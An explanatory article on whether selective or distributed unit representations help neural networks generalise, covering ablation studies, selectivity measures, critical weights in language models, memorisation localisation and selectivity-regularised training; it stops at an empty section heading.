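# Selective representations and generalisation in neural networks

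## What does it mean for a representation to be selective or distributed?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, by passing numbers through layers of simple processing units. Its designers do not decide what the units in the middle layers represent. After training, some of these units respond to one recognisable thing, such as faces or grass, and others respond to a mixture with no obvious name. A representation is selective if one or a few units encode a given thing. It is distributed if many units encode each thing and each unit helps to encode many things. Selective units are much easier to interpret. But since 2018, experiments have suggested that networks that depend on them can perform worse on new inputs, and researchers disagree about how general this finding is.

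### Units, activations and directions

Every unit does the same two things, as Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, explains in a short primer. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and it passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero, so a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on outputs

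a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's are its weights and b is a fixed offset. The number a is the unit's activation for that input. A layer is a set of units that work side by side, usually on the outputs of the layer before. Convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images, apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture, and so produce a whole grid of activations, or feature map. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, treated each map as one unit and averaged its activity over the grid.

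A layer of 500 units produces a list of 500 activations for each input. A direction is any weighted combination of those activations, v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …, and a single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight. A layer can hold information in a combination of units that no single unit reveals. For example, suppose unit A has average activations of 4, 4, 4 and 0 for four classes of image, and unit B has averages of 0, 4, 4 and 0. Neither unit distinguishes the first class from all the others, but the direction A − B does, because its averages are 4, 0, 0 and 0.

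Training starts from small random weights. The network produces an output for a training example, a loss function measures the error, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the error on the training examples can fall almost to zero. This alone is little evidence that the network has learned a general rule, because a large network can memorise the examples. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which left no rule to find, and training accuracy still came close to 100%. Researchers therefore keep a test set of examples that they don't use in training.

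### What counts as generalisation

Generalisation is performance on inputs not used in training. In the least demanding case, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training set, as when a network is trained on most of a collection of photographs and tested on the rest. Morcos and colleagues measured only this kind of generalisation, and noted that a test set from a different but overlapping distribution would be more demanding.

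Freiesleben cites a network that learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Such a network can score well on held-out photographs from the same collection but fail on a husky in a summer garden, because the distribution has shifted even though the task and labels are the same.

Testing a network on a new task shows whether what it learned for one purpose is useful for another. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, fitted a linear classifier to the activations of a network trained to name objects, and it classified scenes into 205 categories with 40.8% accuracy. A network of the same design trained on scenes reached 50.0%. A representation can do well on one test of generalisation and badly on another, so a claim that selectivity helps or harms generalisation means little unless it specifies the test.

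### Measuring selectivity

The most common measure comes from neuroscience. For each class, take the unit's mean activation over all the test images of that class. Call the highest of these means m₁, and call the mean activity across all the other classes m₂. The class selectivity index is

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

When activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average activity for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class.

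A unit can have a high score without carrying much information about the class. Mutual information measures this separately, as the number of bits by which knowing the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. With four equally frequent classes, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. For simplicity, the table assumes that every image produces exactly the mean activation of its class.

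| Mean activation for the four classes | Class selectivity | Information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.81 bits |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.33 | 2 bits |

The unit in the top row identifies the class when it is active, which is only a quarter of the time. Otherwise it leaves three classes possible, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 2 − 0.75 × 1.58 = 0.81 bits of information on average. The unit with means of 4, 4, 0 and 0 never identifies a single class, but it always narrows the four classes to two, which provides 1 bit. The unit in the bottom row identifies every class from its activation alone, yet it has the lowest index of the three because the index measures how concentrated a unit's activation is across classes.

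Class selectivity and mutual information can change in opposite directions in real networks. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, lowered the class selectivity of feature maps but raised their mutual information.

The index has other limitations. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, points out that a unit which is silent for every image except one gets the maximum score of 1, because its mean activation is above zero for that image's class and zero for every other class. In a test set of four classes with 1,000 images each, such a unit would carry about 0.0005 bits of information about an image's class. The index also measures selectivity only for classes. If half the cats and half the dogs in a test set were standing on grass, a unit that responds to grass would score about 0, however reliably it detected grass.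 Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and left open whether their results for classes would also hold for features, the properties of an input that a network represents.

Sparseness is a different property, and the word has two uses. Population sparseness is how few units are active for a given input, and lifetime sparseness is how few inputs activate a given unit. Martin illustrates both with a grid of ten stimuli and ten units in which 24 of the 100 cells are active. The average stimulus activates 24% of the units and the average unit responds to 24% of the stimuli, because both averages count the same cells. The two measures can still differ for an individual stimulus and unit. One stimulus in the grid activates only one unit, but that unit is not a dedicated detector, because it also responds to three other stimuli. Class selectivity does not require lifetime sparseness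 either. A unit that responds to every cat and no dog is perfectly selective, yet it is active half the time if half the pictures show cats.

### From grandmother cells to the sentiment neuron

The debate over selective and distributed codes began in neuroscience. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual system and found that cells at later stages responded to more specific patterns. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended this idea in 1967 and predicted "gnostic" cells for faces, hands and other complex objects. Such cells are now better known as "grandmother cells". *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a joke Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. In it, a surgeon destroys every cell in a patient's brain that responds to the patient's mother. The patient still understands what a mother is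 but has no concept of his own, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

Gross and his colleagues found cells in the monkey brain that fired selectively to faces and hands. But most face cells also fire, if more weakly, to a variety of different faces, and Gross took this as a sign that an ensemble of cells codes each face. The best-known human example is a cell that, according to Roy (2012) in *A theory of the brain*, fired to seven very different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and not to other actresses. But according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the cell also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Experimenters can show a cell only a limited number of pictures, so a cell that seems to respond to only one person may also respond to something they didn't test. Barwich (2019), in *The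 Value of Failure in Science*, treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea, partly because neuroscientists never settled whether it meant a cell for one individual or for a whole category.

Psychologists who built computer models of the mind in the 1980s had to choose outright between localist and distributed representations. The model of reading that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981 was localist: it had one unit for each letter feature, each letter and each word. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) argued for the alternative, mainly on the grounds of generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns of activity for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the changed connections also alter what it predicts about gorillas. If each animal has its own unit, the change affects only the chimpanzee unit, and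 the designer must add another process to extend it to gorillas. When the items are unrelated, the effect of overlap is to corrupt what the network has stored, and Hinton and colleagues noted that people then call it interference.

The distinction between the schemes is less firm than these definitions suggest. Roy, who defends localist coding, observes that in the 1981 model each word activates several letter units and each letter unit takes part in many words. The code is localist for letters but fits the definition of a distributed code for words. Roy holds that the only real test is whether a unit's activity has a meaning without reference to the other units. Calling a unit "selective" therefore requires saying what it is selective for, because the same unit can be part of a distributed code for something else.

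In 2014, Zhou and colleagues trained a deep network on 2.4 million photographs to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and bookshops, with no labels for the objects in them. They showed paid workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each unit and asked for a common theme. In every layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images, and in the later layers many of the themes were objects. A unit can be selective for beds and also form part of a distributed code for bedrooms, together with other object units. Martin objects that the top 60 of some 200,000 images show only what activates a unit most. If the set contains a thousand tables and a unit with tables among its top images doesn't respond to most of them, it is hardly a table detector.

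*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a network with 4,096 units trained to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was given no sentiment labels, but one unit tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on its activation sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Fixing the unit at a high value made the network write mostly favourable reviews, and a low value produced mostly unfavourable ones.

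The sentiment neuron was enough to read off sentiment and could steer the text, but the rest of the layer held the same information in a spread-out form. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that a network keeps its knowledge of a concept in a particular unit: the unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change how the concept figures in the network's predictions. In *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the second condition on the sentiment neuron by ablation, which means removing a unit's influence, usually by fixing its activation at zero. According to Martin's summary, accuracy hardly dropped, and classifiers fitted to 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

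### Levels of description

Whether a network counts as selective therefore depends on the scale at which one describes it. The usual levels are:

- the weights, meaning the strengths of the individual connections
- the units, each with its own pattern of responses
- the directions, which can also overlap, so that a layer encodes more features than it has units (superposition)
- the population, meaning the whole pattern of activity in a layer and how similar it is from one input to the next
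- the algorithm, meaning the steps the network carries out, whichever units carry them out

A score at one level does not determine the score at another. In the earlier example, units A and B have class selectivity of 0.2 and 0.5, while the direction A − B has class selectivity of 1. Hinton and colleagues made a similar point in 1986 when they described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They meant that a brain or a network could have separate modules for mental images and for sentence structure, with a distributed code inside each module.

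Most work on selective units assumed that they matter, which is understandable, since a person can name, check and perhaps adjust a unit for beds or sentiment. Morcos and colleagues suggested instead that highly selective units may be of no special use to a network, or may even harm it, and that explaining a network through them may mislead. If that is right, the parts of a network that people understand most easily are not the ones that enable it to generalise to new inputs.

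## Do networks that generalise poorly depend more on single units?

Morcos and colleagues based this suggestion on two findings. First, networks that lose accuracy quickly as their units are removed also tend to generalise poorly. Second, a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much the network depends on it. Neither finding implies the other, because a network can depend heavily on units that respond to many classes.

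### Cumulative ablation and noise

Morcos and colleagues measured how much a network depends on single units using cumulative ablation. They removed units one after another in random order, by fixing their activations at zero, and tracked the network's accuracy. The accuracy curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance, when no units are left. The area under the curve is larger the longer accuracy holds up as units are removed.

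Morcos and colleagues removed a unit's response to the input by fixing its activation at zero throughout. Fixing it at its average activation would also completely remove the response, but they chose zero because using the average did more damage in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Removing units tests only the directions that coincide with a unit. To test other directions, the researchers added random noise to every unit at once, which pushes a layer's activity along a random combination of units. They scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation and increased it step by step.

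They expected memorising networks to be more fragile on both tests, because memorising takes a longer description. The correct labels of photographs follow from regularities in the images, so a rule can describe them more briefly than a list. Shuffled labels follow no rule and have to be listed in full. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with ten equally common labels, the list takes about 50,000 × log₂10, or 166,000 bits. Storing it must take up more of a network's capacity than a rule would, and therefore more of its directions. A direction picked at random is then more likely to hold information the network uses.

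In this argument, a network relies on single directions if a large share of them matter, not if a few matter enormously. A flat ablation curve doesn't show that a network spreads each piece of information over many units, because the network may have many units that it hardly uses.

### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

Morcos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. They trained versions of each network with different fractions of the labels shuffled. No network can predict shuffled labels for new images, so they measured how much training accuracy each network kept as they removed units. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on correct labels, although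 those with more shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those with fewer. Adding noise to the units had the same effect on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

These networks had to memorise, so the result might have been specific to corrupted data. To check, the researchers trained 200 networks of identical design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. The 200 networks fell into separate clusters, with an abrupt shift in reliance on single units between them, but the same trend also appeared within clusters.

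If reliance on single directions tracks generalisation, measuring it could help engineers choose a network without a test set. In a network trained on MNIST, the area under the ablation curve began to drop when test loss and training loss diverged, which is usually a sign that a network has started to memorise. The researchers also trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between this area and test accuracy. When they drew 48 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area, it was the best of the 48 only 13% of the time, but among the best five 83% of the time. On average, its test accuracy was about one percentage point below that of the best combination.

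A correlation this high makes the area a useful predictor, but it does not show that reliance on single directions causes poor generalisation. The learning rate varied among the 200 networks and could have affected both. The evidence is also limited to image classifiers tested on data from the same distribution as their training set.

More recently, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image classifiers on one set of classes and tested how well their features could be used to distinguish classes they had never seen. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the original classes differed markedly on the new ones. Those whose activations for each class varied along fewer effective dimensions did worse, and the number of effective dimensions predicted performance on the new classes better than the original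 accuracy or the sparseness of the activations did. This fits the idea that overspecialised representations generalise poorly, but the result concerns the pattern of activity across a whole layer, not the effect of removing units.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout, a common training technique, discourages reliance on single units by silencing a random fraction of them at each training step. Morcos and colleagues argued that a memorising network can get round this by copying the same information across several units. Suppose that dropout silences 30% of the units and the network keeps three copies of a piece of information. Dropout silences all three in only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the training steps, so there is little pressure to make more. If an experimenter later removes 80% of the units, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.8³, or 51%.

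The experiments confirmed this. The researchers trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Every network kept its training accuracy until ablation had removed about as many units as dropout had removed in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct labels. Dropout also made memorising harder, since the networks with shuffled labels took longer to train and reached worse solutions at higher dropout rates.

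Batch normalisation had a broader effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently more robust to ablation than those trained without it. It also lowers class selectivity while raising mutual information. Morcos and colleagues did not establish why, but centring may be part of the reason. Batch normalisation centres each map's values before the activation function sets the negative ones to zero, so a map tends to be active for a large share of the images. To score close to 1 on the selectivity index, it would have to be almost inactive for nine classes out of ten. It is more likely to resemble the unit with means of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the earlier table.

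### Selectivity and importance

Batch normalisation made networks both more robust and less selective, which raised the question of whether selective units are useful. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from networks trained on correct labels and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's selectivity. In the MNIST network the rank correlation was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

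The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence against the importance of selective units than it looks. Almost all of it came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Early layers also had lower selectivity, and removing their maps did more damage. These differences between layers would produce a negative correlation in the pooled data even if selectivity had no effect within any layer.

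Mutual information did not predict a unit's importance much better than selectivity did. Importance can be predicted, however, and engineers who shrink networks already use the total size of a feature map's weights to decide which maps to remove. This measure was uncorrelated with selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network.

The evidence supports the claim that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its importance in these networks. The evidence for the further suggestion that selectivity is harmful is much weaker, since it relies on correlations and the side effects of batch normalisation. Unlike later researchers, Morcos and colleagues did not train networks specifically for or against selectivity. They also measured selectivity only for classes, and a rise in total loss does not show whether the damage falls mainly on one class.

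### Language models that depend on a few numbers

Large language models look like counterexamples to the claim about whole networks. They generalise well to new text, yet removing a handful of numbers can severely impair them. Researchers usually measure the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among when it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity means better predictions.

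In many models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMA2-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. One layer's output for a short sentence contained about 40,000 activations. Up to four were massive, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median. Setting these four to zero destroyed the model's performance, while setting four activations of ordinary size to zero had no effect.

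Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced such activations to individual weights. Removing one "super weight" from Llama-7B reduced its average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 70% to 35%, which is close to guessing. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead reduced it only to 69%.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons in 21 models. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked ones to zero until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. Three were enough in a model with 72 billion weights and over 1.1 billion neurons. The neurons in a critical set could substitute for one another. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any three of the four critical neurons did modest damage, but removing all four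 was catastrophic.

The table gives the perplexity of three of these models on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Critical elements set to zero | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite (4 activations) | 5.47 (same 4 set to their averages) |
| Llama-7B | 5.67 | 1,211 (1 weight) | 6.08 (7,000 other large weights set to zero) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.92 | 1,585,571 (4 neurons) | at most 24.85 (any 3 of the 4 set to zero) |

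In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to their averages did no harm, because they barely change from one input to the next and so carry almost no information about the text. They act as the fixed offset b does in the formula for a unit. The rest of the network depends on this constant and fails when it is removed. In the image networks of Morcos and colleagues, by contrast, setting units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero.

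Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, extended the comparison to many more models. Setting massive activations to their averages was harmless in almost every case, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. Zeroing them raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4, and one version of OLMo had no massive activations. A language model can therefore work well whether or not it depends on massive activations.

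A constant accounts for only part of the super weight's effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation it normally produces, Llama-7B recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The critical neurons may also do more than supply a constant, because setting them to zero removes both any constant and any information they carry. But Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons in a given model with any text longer than ten tokens, in all five languages they used. This suggests the neurons' role does not depend much on content.

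Researchers disagree somewhat about how common super weights are. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. But one of these other models was Llama-3.2-1B, in which Owen and colleagues had raised perplexity from 9 to over 6,000 by zeroing massive activations. Qin and colleagues had also found critical neurons in a version of the same model. The null result is therefore better evidence that size is a bad way to find critical weights than that these models have no critical weights.

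Cumulative ablation rarely reveals critical neurons because it removes units in random order. If three neurons out of 1.1 billion are critical, a random set of 1,000 has about a 3 in a million chance of including any of them. When Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 random neurons from models of about this size, perplexity rose only gradually. The critical neurons show that a network can generalise well and still depend on a small set of units, but Morcos and colleagues tested a weaker claim, that losing randomly chosen units does more damage in networks that generalise poorly.

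A direct test on language models would compare models of the same design that differ in how well they generalise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, came close by training a series of models with 7 billion weights and changing one setting at a time. The standard model had a perplexity of 10.1 and a largest activation of 3,818. Without weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, the largest activation rose to 12,275 but perplexity rose only to 10.4. The lowest learning rate gave the worst perplexity in that comparison, 11.8, and a largest activation of 1,447. Rearranging the normalisation steps cut the largest activation to 92 and left perplexity at 10.0. The researchers measured the size of the activations, not the damage from removing them, but the results suggest that massive activations are a by-product of a common design and are largely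 unrelated to how well a model generalises.

### Where memorised items sit

The description-length argument predicts that a memorising network uses many directions in total, but not how many units hold any one memorised item. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the images in a training set wrong labels, which a network can only memorise. For each image, they then removed the most important units one by one until the network changed its answer. This often took only about five units for a memorised image, roughly a third as many as for a correctly labelled one. These units were scattered over many layers, contrary to the common belief that memorisation happens in the last few. If each memorised label depends on a few units, and different labels depend on different units, random ablation will soon destroy some of the labels, which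 would help to explain the steep curves that Morcos and colleagues found.

Maini and colleagues also showed that training can control where memorisation happens. In their variant of dropout, most units work as usual, but each training image also has a few reserved units that are active only when the network trains on that image. Removing the reserved units after training cut accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99% to 3%, but reduced accuracy on the correctly labelled images only slightly. The correctly labelled images that the network then got wrong were mostly atypical or ambiguous.

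Wrong labels are unusual things to memorise because they conflict with what a network learns from the other images, whereas ordinary prose does not conflict with the rest of a language model's training. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small language models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, the repeated items contained strings of random tokens. The researchers tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for the repeated items. One of their two methods worked very well on the random strings but poorly on the natural stories, and both methods damaged the model's general ability more when removing the stories than when removing the random strings. A model can reproduce a natural story by reusing what it has learned about language in general, so there may be no separate set of neurons to remove.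 Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not reach a solution that keeps memorisation separate from general ability.

Other attempts to remove memorised items from trained models have had similar trouble. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports that removing selected neurons or weights from small language models suppressed memorised text but substantially reduced accuracy, especially on mathematical tasks. *Finding DoRI* (2025) reports that, in image generators, removing the weights thought to store a picture did not erase it, but adjusting all the weights did.

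Removing larger components has worked better. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing attention heads, the components that let a language model use information from earlier tokens. When the researchers removed only heads that a language task did not need, the models reproduced less memorised text and largely kept their general ability. Removing heads at random from GPT-2-XL sometimes suppressed even more memorised text, but raised perplexity from 10 to 147. Verbatim recall can therefore be partly separated from general ability, though this does not show that any particular head stores any particular passage.

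Ghosal and colleagues had more success when they separated memorisation during training. They first trained one set of neurons on repeated text and another on all other text. This model generalised worse, and removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. They then let every text train a shared set of neurons and gave each repeated text some extra neurons of its own, much as Maini and colleagues had done with images. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, removing the extra neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and new text. The models predicted new text as well as normally trained models did.

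## Does training a network for or against selectivity change its accuracy?

Removing a unit from a trained network shows how much the finished network relies on it, but not whether the network needed such a unit in the first place, because the other weights were learned while that unit was present. If the removal lowers accuracy, the reason may be only that the rest of the network had adapted to the unit, and if accuracy holds, other units may carry the same information. Batch normalisation and dropout change selectivity during training, but they also change much else.

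Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided these problems by including selectivity in the training objective. They trained otherwise identical networks to be more or less selective and compared their accuracy on new images from the same distribution. They published an extended version in 2021.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

The class selectivity index is differentiable, which means that gradient descent can calculate how a small change to any weight would alter it. Leavitt and Morcos could therefore add it to the loss function:

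loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − αS

The first term is the usual loss for a classifier. For each class c, y_c is 1 if the class is correct and 0 if it is not, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives it. The sum is therefore just the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. S is the network's mean selectivity:

S = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U) Σ_u SI_u

Here SI_u is the selectivity index of unit u, U is the number of units in layer l, and L is the number of convolutional layers. Averaging within each layer first prevents the later layers, which have more units, from dominating the result. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer, which has to be class-selective in any classifier.

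Training lowers the loss, so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it, more strongly the further α is from zero. An α of zero gives ordinary training. If S is 0.35 and α is −1, the second term adds 0.35 to the loss, and training can reduce this by making the units less selective. For comparison, the first term is about 5.3 for a network that assigns equal probability to each of 200 classes.

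### Accuracy at different levels of selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained each network 20 times at each value of α, with different random seeds. Their main test used ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 500 small training images per class.

With ordinary training, ResNet18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Every tested value of α between −0.1 and −2.5 significantly improved accuracy. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Once selectivity fell below about 0.10, accuracy got steadily worse.

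Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 gained nothing from lower selectivity, but lost little.

| Network | Mean selectivity, ordinary training | Mean selectivity, with penalty | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | about 0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | about 0 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
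| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

A network with a mean selectivity of 0.22 could still have a minority of highly selective units that are important for its accuracy. But the index is never negative, so with a mean of 0.01, at most about 1% of the units can have the maximum score, if every layer counts equally. ResNet20 lost only about two points of accuracy at that level. This is better evidence than any ablation that an image classifier can perform well with almost no class-selective units. Freiesleben also concludes from these experiments that selectivity is not necessary for good predictions.

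Raising selectivity reduced accuracy much more than lowering it did. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at α = 0.1, the smallest value tested, and dropped to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20 lost five percentage points by α = 0.7, and VGG16 was also less accurate at every selectivity level above its natural one. At a strength of 2, ResNet18 was about six percentage points more accurate when selectivity was penalised than when it was rewarded.

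In an article for general readers, Meta AI (2020) compared selective units to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it. It also suggested that networks naturally learn as much selectivity as they can without harming their performance. The results for ResNet20 and VGG16 fit this suggestion, but ResNet18 performed better with less selectivity than it naturally learned.

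The effect also depended on the layer. When Leavitt and Morcos applied the penalty only to the first three layers, ResNet18 still improved and ResNet20 was almost unaffected. When they applied it only to the last three, ResNet18's accuracy rose by less than half a point, over a narrow range of α, and ResNet20's fell. Class selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, where the network has to separate the classes. Even there, rewarding extra selectivity immediately lowered accuracy in both networks.

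### Did selectivity move to other directions?

The penalty applies only to single units, so a network could satisfy it by moving selectivity into combinations of units, like the direction A − B in the earlier example. If training only rotated the representation this way, the penalised networks would be just as selective as the others, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether selectivity is necessary.

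Leavitt and Morcos tested this with canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted combination of units in each of two layers so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs in the same way. The correlations give a distance between the layers, which is zero if one layer is a rotated copy of the other. Networks trained from different seeds always differ somewhat, so the researchers first measured the distances among the 20 networks trained with the same penalty (190 pairs). They then compared each of these networks with each of the 20 trained without a penalty (400 pairs).

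The penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another. This was true at every penalty strength for ResNet20 and at all but the weakest for ResNet18, and the difference grew with the penalty. Rotation alone therefore cannot explain the drop in selectivity. But a large distance between representations could reflect something other than class selectivity.

The researchers therefore also searched each layer for the most selective set of mutually perpendicular directions. They fitted the directions on one set of images and measured their selectivity on another. The selectivity of the best set of directions fell as the penalty grew stronger, which suggests that the penalty removed selectivity from the layer as a whole.

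In the last two convolutional layers, however, the result hardly changed with the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggested that the penalty's effect may be limited there because these layers are close to the output. There is good reason to expect this, because a ResNet computes its score for each class as a weighted combination of the averaged feature maps in its last convolutional layer. Each score therefore corresponds to a direction in that layer, and an accurate network needs these directions to distinguish the classes. In the last two layers, the penalty seems to have made the units less selective but left much of the selectivity in other directions. Leavitt and Morcos's conclusion that the penalty lowers selectivity in all directions is therefore too strong for these layers.

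The search has limits in the earlier layers too. It looked for no more directions than there were units, all at right angles to one another, so it could miss features that a layer stores in overlapping directions. The results are also hard to compare with the selectivity of single units. The index requires non-negative activations, so the researchers shifted each direction's values until the lowest was zero. In the example, A − B has averages of 4, 0, 0 and 0 for the four classes. If a single image gave A − B a value of −4, the shift would change the averages to 8, 4, 4 and 4, and the index would drop from 1 to 0.33, although the direction would distinguish the classes as well as before.

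### Other effects of the penalty

A selectivity term in the loss affects every weight in the network, so it could change accuracy for reasons that have little to do with selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos examined whether several such reasons could explain why rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy.

One possible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that rewarding selectivity causes units to die. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every training image, its output is always zero, gradient descent can no longer adjust its weights, and the network loses some of its capacity. Rewarding selectivity did produce more dead units in ResNet20. But when the researchers switched to an activation function that lets a small part of each negative value through, there were no dead units and accuracy still collapsed.

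A unit can also get a high selectivity score by staying silent for almost every image, but accuracy had already fallen at α = 0.7, when most units were still active for more than 80% of the images. The 2021 version also tested whether the reward locks units into whichever class they happen to prefer at the start of training. Nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once, and introducing the reward gradually did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

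Training can also lower a unit's selectivity without changing the information it carries, by adding a constant to all its activations. For example, a unit with average activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 for four classes has a selectivity of 1. If training adds 72 to every activation, the averages become 80, 72, 72 and 72, and the selectivity falls to 8/152, or about 0.05. The next layer can subtract the constant to recover the original activations. Some of the measured drop in selectivity could have arisen this way.

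Added constants probably don't account for all of the penalty's effect. The penalised networks still differed under canonical correlation analysis, which ignores added constants. Leavitt and Morcos also measured each unit's precision, which is the share of its most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among them. The penalty lowered precision as well as the index, and adding a constant doesn't change which images activate a unit most strongly.

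The improvement in ResNet18 is less certain. In the 2021 version, Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a different measure, d′, which divides the gap between a unit's average activation for its preferred class and its average for the other classes by the typical spread of its activations. Adding a constant to the activations leaves d′ unchanged. Penalising d′ reduced accuracy only modestly, in line with the earlier results, but it did not improve ResNet18. The extended version reported an improvement for the larger ResNet50 when the researchers penalised the original index, but again on Tiny ImageNet. Extra terms in a loss often help a network that has too few training images for its size, whatever property they target. This may partly explain the two-point gain.

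The penalty and the reward can also slow training. ResNet18 normally took about 35 epochs, or passes through the training set, to reach 95% of its best accuracy. With α between −2 and 1 it took up to 51, and with stronger settings the number was higher or varied widely. Training lasted 90 epochs and the learning rate was cut at fixed points, so the strongest settings may have done badly partly because this schedule did not suit them. A useful control would apply equally strong pressure to an unrelated property of the units. Without that control, the results at moderate values of α are more informative than the collapse at extreme values.

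### Selective units early in training

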